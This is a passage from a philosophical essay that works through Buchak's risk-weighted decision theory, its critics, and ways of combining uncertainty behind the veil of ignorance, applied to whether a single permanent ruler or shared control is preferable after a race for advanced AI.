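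These results assume that 60, 90 and 10 measure welfare alone. If the utilities already include caution about welfare, as the square-root curve did for Harsanyi's observer, then adding r(p) = p² counts the caution twice, and the break-even probability rises from 0.79 to about 0.85. Like the other rules based only on welfare, Buchak's rule accepts the ruler who guarantees everybody 61.

Buchak leaves room for rejecting the ruler on other grounds. Her rule applies only when the question is how to distribute something, and she allows that securing basic liberties might come first. She also describes a more general version in which lives fall into layers, such as those without basic liberties, those with liberties but too little money, and those with enough of both, and only the needs of people in the lowest occupied layer count. If losing the vote for ever puts a person in the bottom layer,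 the ruler who guarantees 61 puts all his subjects there, and shared control is the better choice for reasons unrelated to risk.

### Taking risks for a stranger

Risk-weighted expected utility doesn't yet give a verdict behind the veil, because Buchak thinks that many risk functions are rational. Two people who agree on every probability and every welfare level could still disagree about having one ruler if their values of k were 1.2 and 1.5. Harsanyi's framework, which she otherwise adopts, requires a single answer.

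To get one, she asks how we decide for other people. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and you don't know whether he has a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle, which are equally likely. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm, leaving him in moderate pain, and would slightly help a pulled muscle. He could reasonably choose either for himself. But Buchak thinks that you should choose ice for him, even if you would choose heat for yourself, and that others could criticise you for choosing heat even if it worked. If a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely, you should use heat.

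Buying him an ice cream is different. If you don't know whether he likes chocolate or vanilla, you may pick either, and learning that most people like chocolate would be a good reason to pick it. But learning that most people would risk the heat isn't a good enough reason to apply it, as long as a sizeable minority wouldn't. Buchak concludes that caution is the default when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, although no particular taste is a default in this way.

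Buchak combines these judgements in her Risk Principle, under which we should choose for other people as they would choose if we know their attitude to risk, and otherwise assume they have the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. "Reasonable" is narrower than "rational" here. A person who never leaves home for fear of a car crash may be consistent, and so rational in the decision theorist's sense, but Buchak thinks that person gives the worst case too much weight.

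The argument as a whole has five premises:

1. People behind the veil agree on how good each life is for the person who lives it.
2. They give themselves an equal chance of being each person.
3. They maximise risk-weighted expected utility.
4. They have the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk.
5. What they prefer settles how society should distribute benefits.

Buchak takes the first two from Harsanyi. Behind the veil, a one-in-five chance of a bad life stands for a fifth of the population having that life, so the weights that the chooser gives to worse outcomes become weights on the interests of worse-off people. Buchak calls the resulting view *relative prioritarianism*. It gives worse-off people priority, but never complete priority, and the priority depends on their rank in society rather than their absolute level of well-being.

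With r(p) = p² and society divided into ten equal groups, the worst-off tenth gets a weight of 0.19 and the best-off tenth gets 0.01. A one-point gain for the worst-off tenth therefore matters as much as a 19-point gain for the best-off tenth. This makes the view much less extreme than Rawls's difference principle. In the previous section's example of dividing AI wealth, the plan that gives 90% of people 80 and the rest 50 scores 50 + 0.81 × 30 = 74.3, well above the plan that gives everyone 60. In Harsanyi's case of the two patients with pneumonia, the dying patient's gain would count three times as much as the other's, but the healthier patient would still get the drug, because the dying patient would gain only months and the healthier one might gain decades.

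### The case for defaulting to caution

Buchak offers two ways to justify her fourth premise. The first treats the cautious attitude as a condition of moral judgement, like the veil itself. We already ask people behind the veil to ignore their social position and their affections. Affections are excluded because if Alice is happiest when Bob is happy, counting her concern for him would count his interests twice. Buchak argues that people behind the veil should likewise set aside their own attitude to risk and use the one we must adopt when choosing for strangers.

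The other justification is that we owe people an explanation when a different choice would have turned out better for them. If you give your acquaintance ice and it fails to help his spasm, you can explain that heat might have caused him intense pain. But if you give him heat and it causes him intense pain, it sounds irresponsible to reply that it might have brought relief. Buchak concludes that people who end up worse off need a stronger justification than people who end up better off. She stops short of maximin because everyone needs some justification.

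People could have the same conversation about one ruler. A tyrant's subject could ask why earlier generations didn't keep control shared, and "he might have been a good ruler" would be a poor answer. Under shared control, someone could complain that a good ruler might have given everyone 90, but "he might have been a tyrant" is a much better reply. Part of the difference between the complaints comes from the size of the losses, since the tyrant's subject loses 50 points and the other person misses out on 30. Expected utility already includes that difference in size. To justify extra weight on top, Buchak needs the complaint of someone at 10 to be stronger, point for point, than that of someone at 60.

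Buchak also cites the health economist Eric Nord's finding that people counted the interests of the worst-off patients about five times as much as those of the best-off, but weren't nearly as cautious about their own health. Expected utility behind the veil can't explain this gap. Her view can, because it lets people take risks with their own lives but requires society to use the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk. She uses the same point to answer Rawls's complaint that utilitarians ignore the difference between one person's gains and another's. On her view, nobody may move welfare from one person to another just because they like gambling.

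### The doubts about it

Thoma distinguishes three views on how to take risks for others: we may use any reasonable attitude to risk, we must use one in particular, or we must use the attitude of the person affected. She finds none of the arguments for these views conclusive, including Buchak's. Buchak says that no reasonable person could fault a decision-maker for caution within reasonable limits, but Thoma points out that Buchak doesn't explain why. A bold person who misses a large benefit because of that caution seems to have a complaint too.

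In later work Buchak has defended the cautious default as a kind of justice among a person's possible future selves, with priority for the selves who would fare worst. Thoma replies that this assumes what the veil argument was supposed to show, that we should give priority to people who fare worst. She adds that the same reasoning would seem to require caution even when we know that the person is bold, which Buchak doesn't accept.

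Actual behaviour doesn't clearly support the principle either. Thoma cites a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu (2020), which found that people were sometimes more cautious when choosing for others than for themselves, and sometimes less. People may often choose badly for others, but Buchak's argument starts from what seems right in cases like the injured shoulder, so it matters if many people treat similar cases differently.

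Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that it can be permissible to take more risk for someone than expected utility recommends, especially when all the options are bad. Suppose shared control had broken down so badly that it gave everyone 20, when a minimally decent life requires 50, and a new ruler had a 10% chance of being good. His rule would have an expected welfare of 18 and a score of only 10.8 with r(p) = p², both below the 20 from shared control. But it would also be everyone's only chance of a decent life. Thoma also describes the opposite view, that people's vulnerability is an especially strong reason for caution. In the running example, shared control already gives everyone a good life, so Hecht's argument doesn't help the case for one ruler.

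Buchak's reasons for the principle are also an odd basis for a broadly utilitarian view. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has combined the principle with total utilitarianism in an argument that bears on human extinction, which a later section discusses. His blog post *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) replies to an objection from Andreas Mogensen, who observes that Buchak's reasons resemble those of T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. Contractualism requires that we be able to justify our choices to each person separately, whereas utilitarianism adds people's interests together. This tension matters less in the running example because everyone there faces the same prospect. A justification that satisfies one cautious person therefore satisfies everyone who is equally cautious.

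### Whose caution counts when everyone is affected?

People differ in how much risk they would accept, but a choice between one ruler and shared control affects everyone. We can't follow Buchak's advice to choose as each person would, because some would accept the gamble of a single ruler and others would refuse it. Her ice-cream comparison implies that a majority's willingness to take a risk doesn't justify imposing it on a sizeable minority, so a vote wouldn't settle the matter either, and the most cautious reasonable people in effect have a veto.

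Buchak doesn't say how cautious a reasonable person can be. She uses r(p) = p² as an illustration and doubts that anyone could draw a precise line between reasonable and unreasonable attitudes. Her default gives each probability the lowest weight that any reasonable risk function gives it. So at a 70% chance of a good ruler, shared control wins if even one reasonable person gives that chance a weight below 0.625, and it is very hard to believe that none would. At 90%, a reasonable person would have to give the higher chance a weight that low, and Buchak's test for reasonableness might well rule this out. Her principle therefore favors shared control fairly clearly at moderate odds, but its verdict is unclear at high odds, which supporters of a single ruler would presumably claim to have.

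Her argument works just as well with other ways of choosing the risk function. The abstract of a talk by Buchak (2026) likewise describes a schema that can be filled in several ways, only one of which is her preferred view. A milder default would give milder priority to the worse off. The default could also be the median attitude in the population. If the median person had k = 1.2, one ruler would score about 62 and win. At k = 1.5, one ruler would score about 57 and shared control would win. Real attitudes may not fit this pattern, because many people overweight small chances of both very good and very bad results. Buchak notes that copying typical attitudes would give extra weight to the very best off as well as the very worst off. Behind the veil, a small chance of an excellent ruler would then count for more than it does under ordinary expected utility.

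Someone who likes risk could object that a veto for the cautious denies everyone the chance of 90. Buchak answers that, in the ordinary case, bold people remain free to gamble with what is theirs. Under shared control they could still, for example, trade guaranteed resources for a chance of more, but they couldn't get any benefits that come only from having one ruler. Even so, the cautious would be worse placed if the decision went the other way, because they would have no way to protect themselves under a permanent tyranny.

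How far we should defer to people's attitudes to risk may depend on what those attitudes are. Thoma contrasts the view of some philosophers that people value safety itself with Buchak's view that a risk attitude is only a way of pursuing other ends. If people value safety itself, someone who gambles with my future takes away something I care about, even if I end up with 90. On Buchak's view, Thoma suggests, I have got everything I wanted if the gamble pays off, and it is less clear that anyone had to respect my caution. She compares a risk attitude of this kind to a habit of always picking the left-hand one of two identical lettuces, which nobody else has a reason to follow. But a preference for safety when one's whole life is at stake seems much closer to a person's character than that habit does.

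### Risky odds and unknown odds

The 70% in the running example is invented, and Rawls thought his parties had no reliable probabilities. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, separates two reasons for focusing on bad outcomes. One is *ambiguity aversion*, which means that someone who doesn't know the odds should decide as if they were unfavourable. The other is the risk aversion described so far, which applies even when the odds are known.

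Suppose we know only that the chance of a good ruler is between 50% and 90%. An ambiguity-averse chooser who is otherwise risk-neutral uses the 50%, scores one ruler at 50 and picks shared control. If better evidence shows that the chance is exactly 70%, her score for one ruler rises to 66 and she switches to one ruler. With r(p) = p², Buchak's chooser scores one ruler at only 49.2 even then, and still picks shared control. Buchak argues that risk aversion is the better foundation for the difference principle, because it picks out the ethical facts that the principle's supporters should care about. This seems right about one ruler too, because most people fear life under a tyrant itself, and learning the exact odds wouldn't make it much less frightening.

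Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, combines Buchak's cautious principle with caution about unknown probabilities. He reaches an egalitarian view on which the value of one person's welfare depends partly on how everybody else fares. He suggests one could take this as evidence that the veil is too sensitive to modelling choices to settle such debates.

Caution of either kind favours shared control only if the worst outcome under one ruler is worse than the worst under shared control, which a later section questions. Nebel (2020) separately argues, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, that Buchak's way of extending her view to uncertain prospects can go against everybody's preferences.

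### Do Buchak's parties know too much?

Weithman aims his objection about class sizes, mentioned in the previous section, at Buchak. Her rule requires the parties to know what share of people would end up in each position, whereas maximin requires them to know only how the worst-off would fare.

His example of a principle whose effects nobody could predict is maximising average welfare. The society would need firefighters, doctors and teachers, and the wages that would attract them depend on how much each person values leisure, how satisfying they find their job, and what they know about other people's pay. Even parties who knew their society's whole economic history couldn't predict the resulting classes.

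Buchak replies in her 2023 paper by asking us to imagine discovering a law of human behaviour under which a certain arrangement always puts 60% of people in the upper class and 20% in each of the other two. Knowing this law wouldn't tempt people behind the veil to favour themselves, since they still wouldn't know their own class, so there is no reason to hide it from them. If class sizes turn out not to matter morally, the decision rule can ignore them.

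Weithman answers that impartiality isn't the only purpose of Rawls's veil. Any such law would depend on a society's technology, culture and markets, and principles that people choose because of those facts apply only where the facts hold and can't be used to criticise them. For example, if the parties accept a principle because of the class sizes that an unfair labour market produces, the principle presupposes that market. Rawls wanted principles that free and equal people could accept whatever society they lived in. Weithman grants that Buchak's framework may still suit narrower questions, such as how to distribute scarce medicines or the costs of climate policy.

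His point about class sizes barely weakens the case against one ruler. In the running example everyone fares the same, so class sizes don't matter. But suppose, as in an earlier example, that a tyrant keeps his favourites at 55 and everyone else at 5, and treat the uncertainty about the ruler and about one's place as a single gamble. With a 70% chance of a good ruler and r(p) = p², shared control wins unless the favourites make up more than about 57% of the population. So the parties don't need to know how many favourites there would be, as long as they are confident that a tyrant wouldn't treat most people reasonably well.

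The 70% itself is more of a problem, because it is a fact about particular candidates, their technology and the institutions that produced them, and Weithman wants to exclude that kind of information. Suppose a society had taught its citizens to admire strong leaders and had found one with a 90% chance of being good. Buchak's chooser with r(p) = p² would score his rule at 74.8 and accept him. Rawls's parties could ask whether a society should choose its government this way, which Buchak's chooser can't do by a calculation that takes the 90% as given.

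How much this matters depends on what we want to use the veil for. Someone advising governments during a race for advanced AI has to use whatever evidence there is about the people who might win, as climate policy has to use forecasts, and Weithman's concession suggests that Buchak's rule may be suitable for that. But the winner's regime would be permanent. People would live under it for generations after the evidence about the first ruler had stopped being relevant. Weithman's objection is strongest in their case, because for them the regime would be part of the basic structure of society.

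## Uncertainty about the ruler and uncertainty about who you are

If a ruler might be a tyrant who favours some people over others, someone behind the veil faces two kinds of risk. She doesn't know the ruler's character, which affects everyone at once, or which person she will turn out to be. Nebel calls these worldly risk and self-locating risk. An ordinary citizen knows who she is, so she faces only worldly risk, but the person behind the veil has to combine the two. How she combines them makes no difference under expected utility theory, but under Buchak's rule it can reverse her choice between one ruler and shared control.

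### Two ways to combine the gambles

The chooser could *pool* the gambles by listing every combination of a kind of ruler and a person she might be, giving each its probability, and scoring the whole list as one prospect. The previous section used this method to find how many favourites a tyrant would need. Alternatively, she could score the *worlds first*. For each kind of ruler, she scores the spread of welfare as if that ruler were certain, then treats the scores as the outcomes of a second gamble.

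Take the running example again, but with the tyrant who keeps a tenth of the population at 55 and the rest at 5. Pooling gives a 70% chance of 90, a 3% chance of 55 and a 27% chance of 5, so the expected welfare is

0.7 × 90 + 0.03 × 55 + 0.27 × 5 = 66.

If we score the worlds first, average welfare is 90 under the good ruler and 10 under the bad one, so expected average welfare is also 66. For a utilitarian, the two methods always agree if the population is fixed, because the average of everyone's expected welfare equals the expected value of average welfare.

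With r(p) = p², pooling gives one ruler a score of 48.8, and scoring worlds first gives 46.9. Pooling adds up probabilities from different worlds before squaring them, whereas the other method squares the shares of people within each world and then squares the chances of the worlds. The difference doesn't change the choice here, since shared control scores 60 either way. But if the tyrant favours 65% of people, one ruler scores 62.2 under pooling and 57.4 when worlds are scored first, so one ruler beats shared control only under pooling. The share of favourites above which one ruler scores higher, 57% in the previous section, rises to about 72% if the chooser scores the worlds first.

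In the original running example, everyone has the same welfare under each ruler, so one ruler scores 49.2 by either method. The choice of method matters only when a ruler would treat people unequally.

### Where pooling goes wrong

Suppose Ann and Bob each represent half the population. Ann would do well under almost any arrangement, but how Bob would fare under a single ruler depends entirely on what that ruler is like.

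| Arrangement | Ann | Bob | Pooled score with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared control | 101 for certain | 26 for certain | 44.75 |
| One ruler | 100 for certain | 50% chance of 100, 50% chance of 0 | 56.25 |

Ann prefers shared control, because 101 is more than 100. Bob does too if he is as cautious as the chooser, because he then scores the gamble at 0.25 × 100 = 25, which is less than the 26 he would get for certain.

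Behind the veil, shared control gives the chooser an even chance of 26 or 101, which is worth 26 + 0.25 × 75 = 44.75. One ruler gives her a 75% chance of 100, because she gets 100 if she is Ann, or if she is Bob and the ruler is good. That is worth 0.5625 × 100 = 56.25, so she picks one ruler even though everyone in the population prefers shared control.

Pooling produces this result because the chooser faces different odds from Bob. He has a 50% chance of ending up at 0, but she has only a 25% chance because she might be Ann. Shared control guarantees Bob 26, whereas for the chooser 26 is the worse of two equally likely outcomes.

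Choosing one ruler in this case violates what we can call the *unanimity requirement*. If everybody would rationally prefer one option to another, given the same probabilities and the same reasonable attitude to risk, we ought to choose the option they prefer. This is the Ex-Ante Pareto principle from Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, adapted to people who needn't maximise expected utility. Nebel argues that Buchak should find it hard to reject this requirement. Her case for the veil relies on being able to justify a choice to each person, and nobody could justify one ruler to Ann or to Bob. The chooser also knows that she is either Ann or Bob, and that either way she would be better off with shared control.

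A defender of Buchak's rule can reply that it was never meant to respect this kind of reasoning. Under her theory, a prospect can be better for you if you are Ann and better for you if you are Bob, yet still score lower overall, for the same reason that the Allais choices can be rational. This reply is much harder to accept here. Someone choosing for herself might have good reason to care about outcomes that didn't happen, but when she is choosing for Ann and Bob, the outcomes that raise the score for Bob's gamble are someone else's.

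### Where scoring worlds first goes wrong

Scoring worlds first gives the right answer for Ann and Bob. Under the good ruler both have 100, which scores 100. Under the bad ruler Ann has 100 and Bob has 0, which scores 25. An even chance of each scores 25 + 0.25 × 75 = 43.75, so shared control scores higher, at 44.75.

However, the method fails in other cases. Suppose two kinds of ruler are equally likely, one who would favour three quarters of the population and one who would favour only the remaining quarter. Favoured people get 100 and everyone else gets 0. Shared control has gone badly and gives everyone 20.

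Each person has a 50% chance of being among the favoured, whichever group they belong to. With r(p) = p² that prospect is worth 25, so everyone would rather have one ruler than a certain 20. But a world with three quarters at 100 scores 0.75² × 100 = 56.25, and a world with one quarter at 100 scores 0.25² × 100 = 6.25. An even chance of those two scores is worth

6.25 + 0.25 × 50 = 18.75,

so scoring worlds first recommends shared control, again against everyone's wishes. Pooling gives 25 and agrees with them.

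The method is cautious about whether the ruler will favour many people or few, but each person's own chances are the same either way. If both kinds of ruler favoured exactly half the population, each world and the gamble would score 25, and one ruler would win.

### Nebel's three methods

Buchak's approach had seemed to offer a way round Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, by letting a society give priority to the worse off and still respect unanimous preferences, as long as its members are cautious in the same way. Nebel illustrates this with two people who can either have 3 each for certain or flip a fair coin to decide which of them gets 8 and which gets 0. Someone who gives extra weight to the worse off scores the unequal outcome at 2 and prefers the certain 3. If the two people maximise expected utility, each values the coin flip at 4, so choosing the certain 3 goes against both their preferences.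 If they follow Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², each values the coin flip at 2 and also prefers the certain 3.

Nebel shows that this doesn't hold in general, using an example with two people, Cat and Dan, two equally likely worlds, and the same weights that r(p) = p² gives. He also considers a third method, *persons first*, which scores each person's own prospect and then scores how those results are spread across people. The table gives all three scores for four of his options.

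| Option | World 1 (Cat, Dan) | World 2 (Cat, Dan) | Worlds first | Persons first | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 32 | 29 | 30 |
| D | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 32 |
| E | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 29 | 32 | 30 |
| F | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31 | 31 | 31 |

Scoring worlds first ranks C above D, although D is better for both Cat and Dan. Cat has an even chance of 32 or 56 under C, and of 32 or 60 under D. Dan has an even chance of 24 or 32 under C, and of 28 or 32 under D. Neither could prefer C, however cautious or bold, which makes this a stronger case than the favoured groups, where an extremely cautious person would have preferred the certain 20.

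Scoring persons first respects unanimous preferences but ranks E above D, even though D leads to a better distribution in both worlds. In world 1, D gives one person 32 and the other 28, while E gives one 32 and the other 24. In world 2, Cat is better off under D and Dan is no worse off. Ranking E above D therefore violates what Nebel calls Statewise Dominance, the principle that if one option would give a better outcome than another however the uncertainty turned out, we ought to choose it.

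To show how odd it is to violate this principle, he imagines that you can find out which world you are in by turning over a napkin. If you looked, you would choose D in either case, since it gives the better distribution. But the method rates E above D, so under it you should not look, even if looking would bring everyone some tiny benefit.

Pooling does well on the first three options because it ranks D highest. But it ranks F above both C and E. C gives a better distribution than F in each world (32 against 31), so pooling violates Statewise Dominance. E gives each person a better prospect than F (also 32 against 31), so pooling also violates the unanimity requirement. Each of the other methods violates only one of the two.

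Nebel argues that Buchak's chooser would pool the two kinds of uncertainty. The chooser cares only about her own possible outcomes and their probabilities, so she has no reason to deal with one kind before the other. Also, in Buchak's formal theory, a prospect assigns a single outcome to each possible state of affairs. "The ruler is bad" doesn't settle how well the chooser fares, because she may be a favourite or a victim, so she has to treat "the ruler is bad and I am Bob" as a separate state. Scoring persons first also requires explaining why she should be cautious about the spread of scores that already include each person's caution.

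### Why other weights don't help

These clashes don't depend on the particular weights. Suppose one country can give its two people either 32 each or 16 and 64, while the two people in a second country will both have 32 or both have 80. With r(p) = p², the equal division in the first country is better overall if the second country is poor, scoring 32 against 27, but the unequal division is better if the second country is rich, scoring 47 against 44. The gain to the person with 64 counts for more when the second country is rich, because she is then the second worst off of the four instead of the best off.

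Now let a coin decide which outcomes people get.

| Coin | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads: second country poor | 32 each in the first country (score 32) | 16 and 64 in the first country (score 27) |
| Tails: second country rich | 16 and 64 in the first country (score 47) | 32 each in the first country (score 44) |

Policy 1 gives a better distribution whichever way the coin lands. But every person has the same chances under both policies, so nobody has a reason to prefer either. A principle that treats policies as equally good when everyone is indifferent between them therefore conflicts with Statewise Dominance. Pooling also treats the two policies as equally good, because both have the same eight numbers.

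The same construction works for any theory on which the importance of helping someone depends on how well off unaffected people are. Nebel finds a matching conflict for any theory on which a person's choice between two gambles can depend on outcomes that both gambles share, such as Buchak's account of individual choice. The philosopher Simon Blessenohl had already found a similar conflict among people with different attitudes to risk, and Nebel shows that the conflict remains when their attitudes are identical.

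He objects to Buchak's step from her account of rational choice to her view that worse-off people have priority. He doesn't claim to have refuted either, although he is inclined to reject both for other reasons. He quotes Derek Parfit's remark that the veil makes people impartial "crudely, like frontal lobotomy", and suggests finding other ways to be impartial that don't require us to forget which person gets what.

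In the choice between one ruler and shared control, this objection is serious against verdicts that depend on pooling, such as the claim that 57% is a large enough share of favourites. It is much weaker against the verdict in the running example, where all three methods agree and every person with r(p) = p² prefers shared control.

### Giving up unanimity

Someone could reject the unanimity requirement, as many egalitarians already do. They think inequality is bad even when it is bad for nobody in particular, so they can accept an option that everyone expects to be worse for themselves. This lets them score worlds first. With the running example's odds, they would then accept one ruler only if a tyrant would treat at least 72% of people well, rather than 57%.

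This has some merit when the ruler is permanent. In the favoured-groups case, at least a quarter of the population will live at 0 whichever ruler comes to power. It is little comfort to those people that the gamble was in their interest before anyone knew the result, and Rawls's parties would surely take their complaint seriously. But the complaint doesn't explain why the method rejects the gamble. If exactly half the population were certain to live at 0, the complaint would be just as strong, but scoring worlds first would accept one ruler.

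Rejecting unanimity doesn't always count against having a single ruler either. If option C in Nebel's table were a single ruler and option D were shared control, scoring worlds first would lead us to choose the ruler, even though Cat and Dan would both be better off sharing control.

This response also fits badly with Buchak's own view. She doesn't think inequality is bad in itself, and she holds that only individuals' interests matter. If no individual's interests favour an arrangement, it is hard to see how her view could justify it.

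Another possibility is to keep unanimity, score persons first and give up Statewise Dominance. Of the three methods, only this one gives different results depending on whether the victims are known in advance. Suppose again that a tyrant would favour 65% of people. If nobody can tell in advance who the favourites would be, every person scores one ruler at 62.2 and prefers it to the 60 under shared control. If the favourites are known to be, say, the members of the ruler's own nation, they score one ruler at about 72 and everybody else scores it at about 47. The persons-first score is then 57.4, and shared control wins. Pooling gives 62.2 in both cases, and scoring worlds first gives 57.4 in both.

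The known minority does seem to have a stronger objection than people who accepted an equal risk. But the method gets this result by ignoring the final distributions, which is also why following it means leaving the napkin alone. A society that followed it might refuse free information about a prospective ruler because the information would reveal who the victims would be, and that is a bad way to make a permanent decision.

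### Limiting the rule to settled outcomes

Buchak can also say that her rule was not meant for such cases. Her 2017 paper assumes that each policy leads to a known distribution, so the only uncertainty behind the veil is about who you are. *Relative Priority* makes the same assumption. She considers evaluating settled distributions more fundamental, but grants that a complete theory would also have to deal with risk.

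That paper also defends priority for the worse off without the veil, which is roughly what Nebel recommends to people who share her view. She compares a society to a chain, whose strength depends on its weakest link. Attaching a link to others doesn't change its strength, but it does change how much that strength matters to the chain. Similarly, a person's welfare doesn't fall when someone else's rises, but it may count for more in judging how well the society is doing.

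Buchak also answers the worry that unaffected people make a difference. On her view, an outcome is always better or worse for a particular group. In the example of the two countries, the equal division is better for the two people in the first country, scoring 32 against 28, whatever happens in the second. Whether it is better for all four people together depends on how the other two fare, since they are part of that group. This seems a fair reply about settled distributions. As Buchak acknowledges, we still have to decide which group's good to promote, but that is easier than usual here because a permanent ruler of the whole world would affect everyone.

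If her rule covers only settled distributions, it ranks a good ruler's world at 90 above shared control at 60, and a tyrant's world below both. It doesn't determine whether to gamble on getting the good ruler, so the score of 49.2 can't come from that rule.

It could come from Buchak's principle about taking risks for other people. Everyone in the running example has the same prospect, so if the principle's default risk attitude is at least as cautious as r(p) = p², we should choose shared control. This argument doesn't need a veil, because nobody has to imagine being anyone else. But it depends on the principle, so the doubts about the principle apply to it too.

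When a tyrant would have favourites, limiting the rule leaves some cases unresolved, though perhaps only a narrow range of them. With a 70% chance of a good ruler and r(p) = p², shared control is the better choice under all three methods if the tyrant would favour fewer than about 57% of people. A chooser could then accept shared control without knowing which method is correct. But one who expected a tyrant to look after two thirds of humanity would have to decide between the methods.

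### Returning to expected utility

The remaining reply is to go back to Harsanyi's rule, under which the order of the two gambles never matters. This needn't mean being neutral about risk in welfare. Suppose that everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare. Bob then values his even chance of 100 or 0 at the same level as a certain 25, exactly as he did with r(p) = p², so he still prefers the 26. Ann still prefers 101 to 100. This time the chooser behind the veil agrees with them:

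Shared control: 0.5 × √101 + 0.5 × √26 ≈ 7.57

One ruler: 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × (0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0) = 7.5

She also agrees with everybody about the favoured groups, where one ruler gives an expected utility of 5 and a certain 20 gives a utility of about 4.47. So a veil can respect cautious people's unanimous preferences, provided that their utilities reflect their caution and the chooser uses the same utilities. If the people were neutral about risk and only the chooser used the square root, she could still overrule all of them.

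Returning to expected utility therefore doesn't settle the choice in favour of one ruler, because the answer in the running example still depends on how the utility function curves. It does rule out making the Allais choices.

She also treats known and unknown victims alike. With square-root utility and a tyrant who would favour 65% of people, one ruler gives her an expected utility of about 8.3, against 7.75 for shared control. She would therefore choose one ruler whether chance would pick the other 35% after the ruler took power or they were a minority who already knew that the ruler hated them. In the second case the minority would object, and she would overrule them because others would gain enough. Unanimity gives the minority no protection, since the ruler's favourites don't share their objection. They would need something like Rawls's equal basic liberties.

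## Which arrangement has the worse worst case

People who share control can go to war with each other, or fail to contain a dangerous technology because nobody can make everyone stop using it. The running example has so far left out these risks. Suppose shared control has a 5% chance of collapsing like this and leaving everyone with a welfare of 0, below the 10 they would get under a tyrant. The rest of the example stays the same.

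Shared control now has an expected welfare of 0.95 × 60 = 57, so a risk-neutral chooser still prefers one ruler, at 66. Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², shared control scores 0.9025 × 60 = 54.15 and still beats one ruler, at 49.2. But someone who follows maximin switches to one ruler, because the worst outcome is now 0 under shared control and 10 under one ruler. The least and most cautious of the three choosers therefore prefer one ruler, and only the moderately cautious one prefers shared control.

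### Why more caution doesn't always favour sharing

The table gives the scores of both arrangements using r(p) = pᵏ for different values of k. Each weight is how much a bad outcome counts towards the score.

| k | Weight on collapse | Shared control | Weight on tyranny | One ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 57 | 30% | 66 |
| 1.6 | 8% | 55.3 | 43% | 55.2 |
| 2 | 10% | 54.15 | 51% | 49.2 |
| 5 | 23% | 46.4 | 83% | 23.4 |
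| 20 | 64% | 21.5 | 99.9% | 10.1 |
| 35 | 83% | 10.0 | almost 100% | 10.0 |
| 50 | 92% | 4.6 | almost 100% | 10.0 |

Shared control wins only when k, the degree of caution, is between about 1.6 and 35. Shared control risks collapse, which is unlikely but worse than tyranny, the fairly likely bad outcome of the other arrangement. A little extra caution mostly increases the weight on tyranny. Going from k = 1 to k = 2 adds 21 percentage points to that weight and fewer than 5 to the weight on collapse. By k = 20, the weight on tyranny has almost reached its maximum, but the weight on collapse keeps growing. At very high k, only the values of the two bad outcomes matter, so shared control loses because collapse is valued at 0 and tyranny at 10.

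Hardly anyone is cautious enough to reach the upper limit. Someone with k = 35 would give up a coin flip between lives worth 0 and 100 for a guaranteed life worth less than a millionth of a point. So the upper switch matters only for people who follow maximin or something very close to it. Rawls would have no reason to use maximin here, since shared control no longer guarantees a satisfactory outcome.

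Harsanyi's observers respond differently. The one whose utility is the square root of welfare chose shared control when it was safe, because its expected utility was 7.75 and one ruler's was 7.59. A 5% chance of collapse lowers shared control to 7.36, so she chooses one ruler, as she would at any chance above about 2%. A fall in welfare from 10 to 0 lowers her utility by 3.16, more than two thirds as much as a fall from 60 to 10. An observer with logarithmic utility would reject shared control at any chance of collapse, however small, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. These observers and Buchak's chooser all seemed cautious in the same way in the original example, but they disagree once shared control has the worse worst case.

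All of this assumes that a single ruler faces no risk of collapse. If he faced the same 5% risk, one ruler would score 62.7 on expected welfare and 44.4 with r(p) = p², and both choosers would decide as they did in the original example. A maximin chooser would be indifferent, since everyone could end up at 0 under either arrangement. The case for one ruler therefore depends on how much he would reduce the risk.

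### How far the numbers can move

The next table starts from the collapse version of the example and changes one number at a time. Negative welfare means a life worse than the one people would have after a collapse.

| Number | Value | Risk-neutral chooser switches to shared control if it is | Chooser with r(p) = p² switches to one ruler if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of collapse under shared control | 5% | (no value is low enough) | above 9.4% |
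| Welfare after a collapse | 0 | above 180 | below −51 |
| Chance of a good ruler | 70% | below 59% | above 74% |
| Welfare under a good ruler | 90 | below 77 | above 100 |
| Welfare under a tyrant | 10 | below −20 | above 20 |

The chooser with r(p) = p² is much more sensitive to how likely a collapse is than to how bad it would be. Doubling the chance of collapse would change her mind, but she could keep her choice even if collapse were far worse than tyranny. Someone who follows maximin ignores how likely the two bad outcomes are and considers only which is worse.

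It isn't obvious that collapse is worse than tyranny. Some people would rather live through a collapse than under a permanent tyranny, because survivors might rebuild. If tyranny and collapse were both valued at 0, shared control would win for every k above about 1.3, and the two arrangements would tie under maximin. Shared control could also fail because somebody seizes power. If a 5% chance of tyranny replaces the 5% chance of collapse, shared control wins for every k above about 1.5. The result that extreme caution favours one ruler therefore holds only if collapse is worse than tyranny.

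### The argument against requiring democracy

Porter and Gibbons give a reason to think that the risk of collapse depends on how people share control. Rawls's parties don't know which generation they belong to, so they have to choose principles they would want every earlier generation to have followed. No generation would want its predecessors to have followed principles that left it with a high risk of extinction.

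They define an existential catastrophe as one that permanently destroys humanity's capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of a good life. Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could do this by killing everyone. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the total risk over the next century is about one in six.

Most of these risks are hard for any political system to handle, because each is unlikely in a given year, many are far off, and understanding them takes technical knowledge. Porter and Gibbons think democracies have three extra problems:

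- **Ignorance.** Learning about politics takes a lot of effort, and a single vote almost never changes the result, so most voters don't bother. Decades of surveys show that typical voters don't know basic facts about their institutions and candidates.
- **Irrationality.** For the same reason, voters have little incentive to reason carefully about politics. Someone who moderates their views may even lose friends in their own political group.
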